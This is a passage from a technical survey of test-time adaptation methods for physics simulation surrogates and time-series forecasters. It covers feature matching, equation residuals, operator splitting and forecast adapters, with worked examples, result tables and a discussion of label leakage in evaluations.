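Each task splits the range of its most influential parameter, such as the reduction in a slab's thickness, into a source part and a target part. The splits come in easy, medium and hard versions.

Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics*, extended SSA to these tasks. Their method, SATTS, stores eight source simulations with their correct outputs. It chooses them by D-optimality, a criterion from the design of experiments. For a set S of samples, let Z_S be the matrix with one row of features per sample. The D-optimal set of size m is the one with the largest

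det(Z_Sᵀ Z_S)

The determinant measures how much volume the samples span. For two samples with two features each, (2, 0) and (0, 2) give 16, while (2, 0) and (2, 0.2) give only 0.16 because they are nearly identical.

Searching every possible set takes too long. With eight samples and more than eight features, the determinant is also zero whatever one chooses. SATTS therefore approximates the criterion:

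1. Compute the source features and subtract their mean.
2. Keep the principal directions that explain a fixed share of the variance, and rescale each to variance 1.
3. Choose the sample with the longest feature vector.
4. Remove from every other sample the part that lies along the chosen one. Choose the longest remaining vector, and repeat until there are eight.

During use, SATTS updates only the part of the network that produces the features, and reduces two losses together. The first is SSA's matching loss, with a weight for every principal direction instead of a cut-off at K. The second is the prediction error on the eight stored simulations, which limits forgetting. SATTS is called "source-light" because it needs only these few simulations during use.

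The stored simulations also serve to select the learning rate. SATTS estimates the target error as

(1/8) Σᵢ βᵢ ‖prediction for sample i − correct output‖², with βᵢ = p_target(zᵢ) / p_source(zᵢ)

The weight βᵢ is larger for samples whose features zᵢ are typical of the target data. SATTS computes it by fitting one normal distribution to the source features and another to the target features. For example, if both distributions have variance 1 and their means are 0 for the source and 1 for the target, a sample at z = 0 has weight 0.61 and one at z = 1 has weight 1.65. If the squared errors of these samples are 1 and 4, their weighted average is 3.6, compared with 2.5 without weights. SATTS tries several learning rates, recomputes this error estimate after every step and stops when it no longer improves.

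The estimate assumes covariate shift, which is reasonable here because the physical laws stay the same. But eight samples are very few, and they may all be unlike the target if its parameters lie far outside the source range.

The table shows the normalised error on the medium splits of SIMSHIFT, averaged over 20 runs. For the last row, Zimmel and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the target data.

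| Method | Hot rolling | Metal forming | Electric motor | Heat sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.561 | 0.161 | 0.109 | 0.747 |
| Tent | 1.825 | 1.251 | 1.132 | 0.876 |
| SSA | 0.566 | 0.215 | 0.336 | 0.746 |
| SATTS | 0.545 | 0.157 | 0.109 | 0.738 |
| Best possible settings | 0.529 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.732 |

SATTS reduced the error by 0 to 3%, and on hot rolling the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.019). Its main advantage is that it avoids making the model worse. On the motor, SSA tripled the frozen model's error of 0.109, adding the stored simulations lowered it to 0.204, and choosing the learning rate automatically brought it back to 0.109. Even the best possible settings reduced the error by less than 6% on every task, so a better way to choose them would help little, and the matching signal itself seems to be the limit.

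The largest gain, 7%, comes from EngiBench, a collection of design problems in which the network generates a shape and a solver tests it. On a heat-conduction task, SATTS lowered the average score from the frozen model's 0.577 to 0.537 (lower is better), while SSA raised it to 0.712. But the standard deviation was 0.56 for the frozen model and 0.49 for SATTS, more than ten times the difference between their averages, so the 7% gain is weak evidence that SATTS helps. On a beam-bending task, the score improved by 4%, again by less than the standard deviation.

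### The residual of a known equation

Feature matching makes no use of the physics. For many simulations, the user knows the equation that the output must satisfy and can check a prediction against it without a correct answer. The heat equation describes how temperature u evolves at position x and time t in a rod:

∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²

The diffusivity κ says how quickly heat spreads. The residual of a predicted field is the difference between the two sides:

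r = ∂u/∂t − κ ∂²u/∂x²

On a grid, differences between neighbouring points replace the derivatives. Suppose three points one unit apart have temperatures 10, 20 and 10, and κ = 0.1. The second derivative in the middle is 10 − 2 × 20 + 10 = −20, so the middle should cool by 2 degrees per unit of time. If the network predicts 19 degrees after one unit of time, the residual is −1 − (−2) = 1, whereas a prediction of 18 would give zero.

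Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations*, used this residual to adjust a surrogate at test time. Theirs is a neural operator, a network that maps a whole function, such as the starting temperature at every point, to another, such as the temperature at all later times. For each new problem, they take gradient steps on a loss with these terms:

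- the mean squared residual inside the region;
- the squared error at the boundary, where the user knows the conditions;
- the squared error at the starting time, where the user knows the initial state;
- an optional anchor, which penalises moving away from the source model's prediction.

The second and third terms are essential because a constant field, which has no change in time and no curvature, satisfies the heat equation with zero residual. In the example, a prediction of 15 degrees everywhere and at all times has zero residual but is wrong by 5 degrees at each of the three starting points. Similarly, a collapsed classifier minimises entropy by giving the same answer for every input. *Learning in Sinusoidal Spaces with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) shows that very wide networks with random starting weights output nearly constant functions. A network that trains on the residual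 alone can therefore start close to a constant solution.

Boundary conditions help only if they determine the solution. In an example from *A hands-on introduction to Physics-Informed Neural Networks for solving partial differential equations* (2024), a network was used to solve a Poisson equation with conditions that fixed the solution's slope at the edges but not its value. Because adding any constant to a solution gives another solution, the network reached a low loss with an answer that was off by 3.47 everywhere.

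### A small residual with a large error

Even with complete conditions, a solution with a small residual can have a large error. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear equation, Au = f. Let σ be the smallest factor by which the matrix A multiplies the length of any vector, and let v be a vector of length 1 that A scales by this factor. Adding e · v to the correct solution creates an error of size e but a residual of only eσ. If σ = 0.001, an error of 1 leaves a residual of 0.001. Equations for turbulent flow at low viscosity and for high-frequency waves tend to have directions in which large errors leave small residuals.

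They tested the effect on two kinds of fluid flow. The harder one is Kolmogorov flow, which a wave-shaped force keeps turbulent. The table shows the relative error and the residual of a physics-informed neural operator before and after optimization steps to reduce the residual at test time.

| Test | Error before | Error after | Residual before | Residual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov flow, source conditions | 0.081 | 0.211 | 3.49 | 0.048 |
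| Kolmogorov flow, new viscosity | 0.313 | 0.047 | 3.51 | 0.003 |
| Kolmogorov flow, new force | 0.704 | 0.206 | 12.2 | 0.023 |
| Kolmogorov flow, finer grid | 0.132 | 4.45 | 4.85 | 0.077 |
| Milder flow, source conditions | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.00085 | 0.00002 |
| Milder flow, new force | 0.557 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.00004 |

The update helped most when new physics made the first prediction poor. It more than doubled the error on Kolmogorov flow under the source conditions, where the frozen model was already good. The residual fell in every row, so a user who watched only the residual would have missed this increase in error.

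A frozen model's error can also grow while the residual barely changes. In one experiment in *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (2026), the error was 5.3 times as large outside the training range as inside it, but the residual was only 1.05 times as large. In a second experiment, the residual did rise tenfold.

Running time is another objection. On the milder flow, the test-time steps took 43.7 seconds per case, nearly twice as long as the solver. Someone who knows the equation and all the conditions could run the solver instead.

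Jiang and colleagues instead feed the residual at every point into a second network, which is trained on correct solutions to propose corrections and keeps its weights fixed during use. On Kolmogorov flow, the method's error was 0.008 under the source conditions, where it took 0.43 seconds per case, and 0.034 at the new viscosity. On a finer grid for the milder flow, it did worse than the test-time steps (0.040 against 0.017).

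### Estimating a physical parameter

The residual is more clearly useful in inverse problems, where the user has observed the field and wants the parameter. In the rod example, the middle point cools from 20 to 18 degrees and the network has to infer κ. If it predicts 0.15, the residual is −2 − 0.15 × (−20) = 1, and a gradient step lowers κ towards 0.1. The observed field is fixed, so the network cannot reduce the residual by flattening it. A constant field still gives no information about κ, since every value fits it.

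Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *PDEInvBench*, built a benchmark of such problems from five physical systems, including reaction–diffusion, fluid flow and shallow-water waves. They first trained networks on fields with known parameters, which worked better than training on the residual. At test time, they took 50 gradient steps to reduce the squared residual plus an anchor term that penalizes relative change from the frozen network's answer.

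The update improved reaction–diffusion predictions by 10 to 100%, mostly for parameters at the edges of the range and for starting states the network had not seen. The improvement was negligible on both fluid-flow datasets, perhaps because the viscous term is so small that the residual barely depends on the viscosity. Goel and colleagues report that the update never did appreciable harm, and they recommend it whenever computing time allows.

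Measured fields would be harder to work with than simulated ones, because the residual needs derivatives and differentiating amplifies noise. In tests on noisy fields, networks given derivatives as extra inputs were less robust than networks without them.

### Searching for a combination of learned operators

Sometimes the user does not know the equation but has observed the system for a while. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (Serrano, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses these observations without changing any weights. The method starts from DISCO, a model that reads a short trajectory and produces the weights of a small network, called an operator, that predicts how the system changes. Each training trajectory contains only one physical effect, such as advection (transport by a current) or diffusion, and applying DISCO to these trajectories gives a dictionary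 of operators.

For a new system, they observe 16 consecutive snapshots and look for a set of operators whose sum predicts each snapshot from the one before:

1. Test every operator in the dictionary alone and keep the best few, usually four.
2. Extend each of these with every operator in the dictionary, and again keep the best few combinations.
3. Stop when the fit improves by less than 5% or the combination has five operators.
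4. Use the best combination to predict the future.

To apply a sum of operators, they use operator splitting, an old numerical technique. Lie splitting applies the first operator for a full time step and then the second. Strang splitting applies the first for half a step, the second for a full step, and the first for another half. For example, suppose a quantity decays at a rate equal to its value while a source adds 1 per unit of time. At a value of 1, the two effects balance, so the value should stay at 1. With a step of 0.1, Lie splitting (decay, then source) gives 0.9048 + 0.1 = 1.0048. Strang splitting (half the source, the decay, half the source) gives 1.05 × 0.9048 + 0.05 = 1.0001.

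Combining operators can also take the model beyond its training range. Training covered advection speeds up to 1, but three operators with speeds 1, 1 and 0.5 combine to give a speed of 2.5. The table shows the average relative error over the predicted steps. GEPS fine-tunes part of a network by gradient descent on the observed snapshots.

| New system | DISCO without search | GEPS | Search over operators |
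|---|---|---|---|
| Advection at speeds 1 to 3 | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.052 |
| Diffusion at strengths 1 to 3 | 0.159 | 0.267 | 0.002 |
| Advection and diffusion together | 0.170 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| Reaction and diffusion together | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.089 |
| Frictionless flow and diffusion together | 0.572 | 0.786 | 0.066 |
| Nonlinear advection and diffusion together | 0.085 | 0.039 | 0.056 |

The search beat every competing method on six of the seven new combinations tested. On the other, shown in the last row, a transformer called Zebra did best, with an error of 0.022. Adding up the known coefficients of the selected operators also gives an estimate of the new system's parameters that becomes more accurate as the search continues.

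The search is computationally heavy: on advection and diffusion, with four candidates, 256 operators and 16 snapshots, each round takes about 16,000 operator evaluations. Serrano and colleagues expect this to become a bottleneck in 3D. All the operators must also work on the same kind of input and output, and the search cannot exactly reproduce an effect that no operator resembles.

### What each approach needs to know

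| | Feature matching (SATTS) | Equation residual | Operator splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source data | eight simulations with correct outputs, feature statistics | nothing beyond the trained network | a dictionary of operators |
| About the physics | nothing | the full equation | nothing, but the dictionary must contain the relevant effects |
| About the new case | its input parameters | initial and boundary conditions, or an observed field if the parameter is unknown | 16 consecutive true states |
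| What changes | the layers that produce the features | the network's weights | no weights |

An engineer predicting the final shape of a slab before it is rolled has no trajectory to observe, so operator splitting is not an option. Feature matching works with the little information available, and its gains are correspondingly small. Zimmel and colleagues suggest adding physical constraints next. The engineer would then also have to supply the equations and the conditions at the rolls, which the solver needs too.

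Operator splitting had the largest gains of the three, and it is the only one that is always given part of the true outcome. The 16 snapshots act as labels, even though nobody annotated them. Forecasters also get labels without annotation, but only after they have issued the forecast.

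## 2025 to 2026: Time-series forecasts corrected by labels that arrive late

When a network forecasts the next day's electricity demand, the true demand becomes known a day later. Test-time adaptation for forecasting then computes the forecast's error and trains on it.

### Which labels exist, and when

Suppose a model forecasts the next 24 hours every hour. The forecast made at step 100 covers steps 101 to 124. The operator can check one of its values at step 101, six at step 106, and all 24 at step 124. The first p true values, which arrive within p steps, are a partial label. The complete set of 24 is the matured label, and the wait for it is the label delay.

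At step 124, the 24-step forecast made at step 100 has matured, meaning that all its true values are known. The forecast from step 101 has 23 known values, and the one from step 123 has one. A method that learns only from matured labels therefore learns how well the model forecast at step 100. Partial labels give newer evidence, but only about the first few steps ahead, which are usually the easiest to predict. The delay grows with the forecast horizon H, the number of steps in each forecast. The usual benchmarks go up to 720 steps, or 30 days for an hourly model.

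The simplest correction, which is much older than neural networks, adjusts a fixed model's next forecast by its recent errors. If recent forecasts were 3 units too low, the forecaster adds 3 to the next one. Economic forecasters use this method, which *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) calls intercept correction. The newer methods learn corrections that vary with the input and with how far ahead the forecast is.

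### Calibrating the input and the output

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, proposed TAFAS, which keeps the forecaster frozen and places a small trainable module on each side of it. The input module adjusts the look-back window, the last L observed values that the model reads. The output module adjusts the forecast. For each variable, a module computes:

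x′ = x + tanh(α) · (W x + b)

W is a square matrix (L × L for the input, H × H for the output), b is a vector, and α is a single number. The gate, tanh(α), scales the correction, W x + b. If the frozen model forecasts 20 for some hour, W x + b is 3 and the gate is 0.2, the corrected forecast is 20 + 0.2 × 3 = 20.6. W and b start at zero, so the first forecasts equal those of the frozen model.

TAFAS chooses how long to wait for partial labels from the data's dominant period. It applies a Fourier transform to the look-back window, picks the variable with the most signal power and finds that variable's strongest frequency f, in cycles per window. The wait is p = L/f, rounded up. Hourly data with a daily cycle completes four cycles in a window of 96 steps, so p = 24. With a horizon of 96 steps, an update then goes as follows:

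1. TAFAS collects the forecasts from steps 100 to 124.
2. At step 124, the first of them has 24 known values. TAFAS updates both modules to lower the squared error on these values, plus the squared error on the most recent older batch whose labels have all matured.
3. It recomputes the 25 forecasts with the updated modules and replaces every value from step 125 onwards.

The third step revises forecasts that the operator has already received, so it does not help anyone who acted on the forecast at step 100. At step 124, the operator could also run the frozen model again on the latest 96 values. The revised forecast is therefore useful only if it is more accurate than this new one for the same hours, and comparing it with the frozen forecast from step 100 does not test this.

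Kim and colleagues tested six forecasters on seven datasets. Four of the datasets, called ETT, contain readings taken from electricity transformers hourly or every 15 minutes, and the others cover exchange rates, illness and weather. For forecasts of 336 steps, TAFAS lowered the average squared error of iTransformer, a transformer neural network, by 4.95% and that of DLinear, a linear model, by 5.20%. For 720 steps, the reductions were 5.76% and 6.30%.

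Kim and colleagues also applied TAFAS to Chronos, a foundation model, meaning one trained on a large collection of series for use on new ones. On one ETT dataset, its error fell by 45%, from 1.385 to 0.761. That was still about twice the error of a frozen DLinear trained on that dataset, which was 0.371.

TAFAS can also make forecasts much worse. When iTransformer used Dish-TS, an added component that predicts the level and scale of future values, TAFAS raised the model's error on exchange rates at all four horizons. At 720 steps, the error rose from 0.919 to 1.529. With two other normalisation components, TAFAS lowered the error on the same data.

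Adding modules worked better than changing the forecaster itself. In 720-step forecasts on the first hourly ETT dataset (ETTh1), iTransformer had an error of 0.786 when frozen, 0.776 after updates to its layer normalisation, 0.832 after updates to all its weights, and 0.704 with the modules TAFAS adds.

The matrices are large, however. With 720 steps and seven variables, the output module alone has 720 × 720 × 7 ≈ 3.6 million weights. Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, introduced PETSA, which replaces W with a product of two thin matrices, A and B:

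x′ = x + tanh(α x) A B + b

All variables share A, which has r columns, and each variable has its own B with r rows. For r = 16, the same module needs 720 × 16 + 16 × 720 × 7 = 92,160 weights. The gate now depends on the input as well as on α.

PETSA also changes the loss, to compensate for the smaller modules. It adds three terms:

- The Huber loss grows linearly for errors above 0.5, so one outlier counts for less. An error of 3 costs 1.375, where half the squared error would be 4.5.
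- A frequency term compares the Fourier transforms of the forecast and the outcome, to preserve periodic patterns.
- A structural term compares correlations, means and variances over short stretches.

Across all combinations of dataset, forecaster and horizon, PETSA had the lowest error 127 times and TAFAS 88 times, and PETSA used up to 33.6 times fewer parameters. The differences in error were small. On ETTh1, iTransformer's average error was 0.557 when frozen, 0.541 with TAFAS and 0.538 with PETSA. On the weather data, TAFAS had an error of 0.244 and PETSA 0.246.

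TAFAS gives each variable its own matrix, although the errors of different variables are often related. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lets the variables' corrections influence one another. With DLinear as the forecasting model, its error was on average 4.5% lower than that of TAFAS.

Neither TAFAS nor PETSA changes its learning rate when the data shift suddenly. *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting* (Grover and Etemad, 2025) presents DynaTTA, which extends TAFAS with a learning rate that depends on the measured shift. The same measurement also controls the gates. According to *RG-TTA* (2026), the rate is a sigmoid function of how unusual the latest error is, how far the model's internal features have moved from a store of recent ones, and how far they have moved from a store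 of representative ones. If errors have averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an error of 0.55 is three standard deviations above average. A sigmoid maps 3 to 0.95 and 0, the value for an average error, to 0.5, so on this measure alone the learning rate would almost double.

A broken sensor also raises the error, so the method would learn fastest from faulty data. Grover and Etemad report consistent improvements, including on a benchmark they built, which has thousands of series with different types and strengths of shift. Another group had trouble reproducing DynaTTA's results from the released code and left it out of their main comparison.

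### Correcting only the output

*COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) dropped the input module because its effect on a frozen network is hard to predict. A comparison in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) suggests that removing it loses little accuracy. On ETTh1, removing the input modules from TAFAS and PETSA changed the error by less than 1% for all three forecasters and all four horizons.

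COSA's single module reads the frozen forecast y together with a context vector c, which summarises recent true values:

y′ = y + tanh(g) · (W [y, c] + b)

The context holds ten averages, each over B consecutive observations. With B = 48 hourly values, it describes the level of the series over the past 20 days. Suppose the model forecasts 20 while the recent level is 26. If W has learned to add half the difference and the gate is 0.8, the corrected forecast is 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4.

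When B forecasts and their outcomes are available, COSA takes up to three gradient steps. It starts each batch at the same learning rate and halves the rate if the loss rises. Im and Kwon also tried a two-layer module, but the single linear layer was faster and, on average, 5.7% more accurate. COSA needs complete labels, and Im and Kwon leave learning from partial ones to future work.

Across six forecasters and six datasets, the reported errors were 13.9% to 17.0% lower than the frozen models' and 10.5% to 13.1% lower than those of earlier adapters. The gain was largest at 720 steps, where the version with B = 48 had 32% less error than the frozen models.

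### A second forecaster beside the first

The adapters so far train by gradient descent, and those with an input module also need gradients to pass through the forecaster. ELF, from *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), needs only the forecasts of a pretrained model. It trains a small linear forecaster on the incoming series and combines the two forecasts:

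y′ = w · (pretrained forecast) + (1 − w) · (linear forecast)

The linear forecaster is a ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty λ on large weights. It predicts the future from the Fourier coefficients of the look-back window. If x holds the inputs and y the outcomes, the best weights are:

W = (Σ x xᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ x yᵀ

The method can therefore store two running sums instead of the past data. Suppose there is a single input, the first two pairs are (1, 2.2) and (2, 3.8), and λ = 0.1. The sums are 5 and 9.8, and the weight is 9.8 / 5.1 = 1.92. A third pair, (3, 6.3), raises the sums to 14 and 28.7, and the weight becomes 2.04. Recursive least squares updates the inverse directly.

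An online rule sets w from each forecaster's past error. One standard rule weights each forecaster in proportion to exp(−η × past error). With η = 5 and past errors of 0.5 for the pretrained model and 0.3 for the linear one, the shares are 27% and 73%. If the pretrained model becomes more accurate than the linear one again, its share rises, which limits the harm from a poor linear fit.

ELF improved several foundation models on the standard benchmarks. Its memory use grows with the number of variables because it stores separate sums for each one. *Local and Global Recursive Ridge Regression for Online Residual Correction* (2026) points out that these sums also grow with the square of the number of frequencies, so keeping twice as many frequencies takes four times the memory.

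### Small corrections fitted before use

The delta-Adapter, from *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026), also surrounds a frozen forecaster F with two corrections, but limits how large each can be:

y = F(x + δ₁(x)), then y′ = y + δ₂(y)

Another component learns which inputs are worth changing for each forecast step. The bounds limit how far a badly trained adapter can move a forecast, but they also prevent the adapter from fully correcting a large shift.

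Two more correctors adjust the uncertainty of the forecast. The first learns offsets for the forecast's quantiles, such as the 90% quantile, which the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. The second widens or narrows the forecast interval according to the expected error. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width from past errors so that the interval contains the outcome at a chosen rate. This guarantee normally assumes that past and future errors come from the same distribution, and a shift in the data breaks that assumption.

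*Learning What to Share* (2026) compared its own corrector with the delta-Adapter, which it fitted before use and did not update afterwards, so the delta-Adapter learned nothing from late labels. The delta-Adapter was more accurate on average with all three forecasters, but its two networks had more parameters than the paper's corrector in every setting, typically about 750 times as many. When the paper shrank these networks to typically about five times the corrector's size, the corrector was more accurate on average with both transformers, but not with DLinear. Much of the delta-Adapter's advantage on the transformers therefore came from its size.

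### Spreading early errors over the remaining steps

In *STEPS*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) doubt that a few partial labels are enough to train on. They use the known errors to estimate the errors still to come, assuming that errors change smoothly from one step to the next.

After the first a true values arrive, STEPS computes the errors R = truth − forecast for those steps and builds the correction in four stages:

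1. It subtracts a straight line fitted to R and spreads what remains over the whole horizon with the matrix P = (DᵀD + αI)⁻¹. D takes the difference between neighbouring steps, so P favours corrections that change little from step to step.
2. It adds a second component that applies the average known error to every step. A small ridge regression on R sets the weights of the two components, and STEPS limits their size.
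3. A memory holds the average error at each step ahead, taken from earlier forecasts that have matured. A network trained beforehand turns this memory and the current errors into a correction for distant steps.
4. STEPS adds the two corrections, giving the memory more influence at later steps, and limits the total.

For a horizon of three steps and α = 1, the first column of P is (5/8, 2/8, 1/8). A remaining error of 0.8 at the first step adds 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the corrections for the three steps. Liu and colleagues describe this as a boundary-value problem, in which known values at the edge determine the values inside. But their formula does not keep the known error fixed, since the correction at the first step is 0.5 rather than 0.8.

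The reported average error is 26.8% below that of the frozen models, a reduction 12.8 percentage points larger than the best competing method's. With DLinear, only spreading the early errors reduced the error by 20% at 96 steps but by 5% at 720. Using only the memory component reduced it by 13% at 96 steps and 25% at 720. The first few errors therefore carry little information about an outcome hundreds of steps away.

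The correction also covers steps whose true values are already known, where it can fit the errors directly, so a score over the whole horizon would overstate its accuracy. In a separate test, the methods were given only three true values of a 96-step forecast and scored on later steps. STEPS lowered DLinear's error on steps 4 to 27 by 0.5% to 14.5%, depending on the dataset. On the last 24 steps, the change in error ranged from a 6.2% reduction to a 2.1% increase. TAFAS, PETSA and COSA each had higher error than the frozen forecast on the last 24 steps for five of the six datasets, by up to 32%.

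STEPS was also less sensitive to faulty data. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% to 20% of the revealed values with large outliers, forecast error rose on average by 34% with TAFAS, 48% with PETSA and 68% with COSA, and by less with STEPS. Removing the limit on the total correction made STEPS slightly more accurate on clean data but more sensitive to outliers. Liu and colleagues expect STEPS to fail after an abrupt change, when the first errors are of little use for predicting the later ones.

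### Borrowing errors from similar windows

A new series has no matured forecasts of its own, but similar series may have many. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, collect past windows from the same field, such as other patients' glucose readings, and store the error that the frozen model made on each. For a new forecast, RACE does the following:

1. It finds the 60 stored windows that are most similar in both their history and the model's forecast.
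2. It rescales their errors to the new series, and discards those that differ strongly from the rest or vary much more.
3. It averages the remaining errors into a proposed correction.
4. A gate, a classifier made of decision trees, applies the whole correction or none of it.

The rescaling leaves an error unchanged in its original units if the typical sizes of the two series are within a factor of four of each other. If the stored series averages 100 and the new one averages 10, an error of 5 becomes 5 × 4 × 10/100 = 2.

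Shi and colleagues tested RACE with four foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, on 64-step forecasts. It lowered the squared error by 20% to 23% on glucose readings, but by only 1% to 2% on the load of web and cloud services. Glucose follows smooth patterns that patients share, whereas services with similar load histories often diverge later. In one web example, the frozen model's forecast already followed the average level of a rapidly fluctuating series, and RACE's correction made it worse.

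The filter and the gate mattered most where the stored errors were unreliable. On the web data, averaging all 60 errors without the filter or the gate raised the mean absolute error 5.8% above that of the frozen models, while RACE lowered it by 1.4%. On the glucose data, this plain average did about as well as RACE, but applying one average correction to all series, without looking for similar windows, reduced squared error by only 3.8%.

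RACE adapts to each new series, but its library was fixed before the test period, so unlike TAFAS and COSA, it did not learn from the latest errors in these tests.

### Costs and reported gains

| Method | Where the correction enters | What it learns from | Work during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | input and output | partial and matured labels | gradient steps, partly through the forecaster |
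| PETSA | input and output | partial and matured labels | the same, with far fewer parameters |
| DynaTTA | input and output | as TAFAS, at a rate set by the shift | as TAFAS, plus measuring the shift |
| COSA | output | matured labels | up to three gradient steps per batch |
| ELF | output, as a weighted average | past windows and their outcomes | exact formula, no gradients |
| delta-Adapter | input and output | labelled data before use | two small networks, no updates in the test above |
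| STEPS | output | partial labels and averaged matured errors | exact formula and one fixed network |
| RACE | output | matured errors on similar windows | a search and a fixed classifier |

Fewer parameters do not always make a method faster. Im and Kwon measured the average time and memory that three adapters used on the same computer. TAFAS had 1.25 million parameters and took 73 milliseconds to adapt to a batch. PETSA had 58,000 but took 88 milliseconds and used twice as much memory. COSA had 1.21 million and took 80 milliseconds. COSA produced a corrected forecast in 1.25 milliseconds, compared with 11 for TAFAS and 12.6 for PETSA.

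The reported gains are hard to compare because each group used its own set-up. For iTransformer's 720-step forecasts on ETTh1, TAFAS lowered the error by 10.4% in experiments by Kim and colleagues, 5.6% in those by Medeiros and colleagues, and 6.1% in those by Im and Kwon. The frozen model's error was 0.786 in the first set of experiments and about 0.70 in the other two, so a weaker starting model probably explains part of the difference.

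The next table gives the squared errors that Liu and colleagues list with DLinear. Their figures for the other adapters match those of Im and Kwon to four decimals, which suggests that Liu and colleagues copied them instead of running those methods again. The COSA column shows results for the version with B = 48.

| Dataset and horizon | Frozen | TAFAS | PETSA | COSA | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
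| ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.470 | 0.462 | 0.459 | 0.457 | 0.375 |
| ETTh1, 720 steps | 0.712 | 0.682 | 0.674 | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| Exchange rates, 96 steps | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| Exchange rates, 720 steps | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.349 | 0.422 |
| Weather, 96 steps | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.119 |
| Weather, 720 steps | 0.364 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.258 | 0.235 |

COSA's 61% reduction on exchange rates at 720 steps is far larger than the roughly 1% that TAFAS and PETSA gained there. The data are daily, so the complete outcome of a 720-step forecast is known only after about two years or more. An adapter that learns only from complete outcomes would be correcting today's forecast with errors from one made at least that long ago. A long horizon gives the level more time to drift, which leaves more for a correction to fix, but the gain is still surprisingly large for such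 old evidence. It depends on whether the experiment withheld each outcome until its date, which *Training on the Future* (2026) examined for TAFAS and COSA.

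## 2026: Forecast adapters tested without access to future data

The actual values for a 24-step forecast issued at step 100 are not all known until step 124, but many online forecasting experiments let the model train on all 24 at step 101, just before it issued its next forecast. That forecast covers steps 102 to 125, so the model had already trained on 23 of the 24 values used to score it. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) defines this error, called leakage, as scoring a model on time steps that its parameter updates have already used.

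Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of this error on FSNet and OneNet, which are built for online learning, and on PatchTST, a standard transformer. They updated each forecaster by one gradient step at every time step, first with the leaky label and then with the newest label that would be complete by then in real use. The table shows squared errors for 24-step forecasts on ETTh2, one of the hourly electricity transformer datasets.

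| Forecaster | Leaky label | Complete label |
|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.687 | 3.079 |
| OneNet | 0.532 | 2.965 |
| PatchTST | 1.664 | 2.092 |

OneNet looks three times as accurate as PatchTST in the leaky test but is clearly worse in the realistic one. Across five datasets and three forecast horizons, the average error was 107% higher with realistic updates than with leaky ones. Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to drift in the data before the labels arrive. Part of it must also come from the model having seen most of the answers in the leaky test, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

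### Learning only from matured labels

In *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (May 2026), Haochun Wang and colleagues examined which labels TAFAS, PETSA, DynaTTA and COSA learn from.

TAFAS, PETSA and DynaTTA use the first observed values in a forecast period to revise the rest of the forecast. The same values could instead be used as input to a newer forecast. Haochun Wang and colleagues compared the two uses on the time steps that both forecasts cover. In batches of 97 forecasts, the revised first forecast was generally worse than the unrevised last one, and many forecasts from the middle of the batch were already as good as the revised one. An operator who can rerun the model therefore gains little from the revision.

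They raise a different objection to COSA, which trains on the outcomes of a whole batch. Suppose the horizon is 96 steps and a batch holds the 48 forecasts issued at steps 0 to 47. The batch's outcomes run to step 143. The next batch's first forecast, issued at step 48, covers steps 49 to 144. If COSA updates on the first batch before making the next batch's forecasts, it has already trained on 95 of the 96 values it must predict at step 48.

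Their stricter protocol allows an adapter to learn from a batch only after every outcome in it has arrived. The batch above becomes usable at step 143. The rule makes adapted forecasts somewhat less accurate. With iTransformer and 720-step forecasts on ETTh1, the frozen model's error was 0.701. TAFAS lowered it to 0.659 with partial labels and to 0.676 with matured labels only. At 96 steps, the two versions of TAFAS had almost the same error.

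Some newer methods also account for the delay in labels. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* updates its adapter only after the labels arrive, H steps late. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026) uses the errors already visible in unfinished forecasts as inputs, but learns how they relate to later errors only from forecasts whose true values have all arrived.

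### FAC: corrections by frequency

Haochun Wang and colleagues also found that TAFAS and PETSA change a forecast in much the same way at all frequencies. Their own method, frequency-aware calibration (FAC), can change one cycle without touching the others. Like TAFAS, it has a gated module on each side of the frozen forecaster. Each module computes:

x′ = x + tanh(α) · iFFT(W ⊙ FFT(x) + B)

FFT is the fast Fourier transform, which splits a series into cycles of different lengths, and iFFT reverses it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each frequency's coefficient by its own weight in W. If the daily cycle has a coefficient of 4 and a weight of 0.25, and the gate tanh(α) is 0.5, the module raises the coefficient to 4 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 4 = 4.5. The weights are complex numbers, so they can also shift a cycle in time. The offset B can add a cycle that is missing from the forecast.

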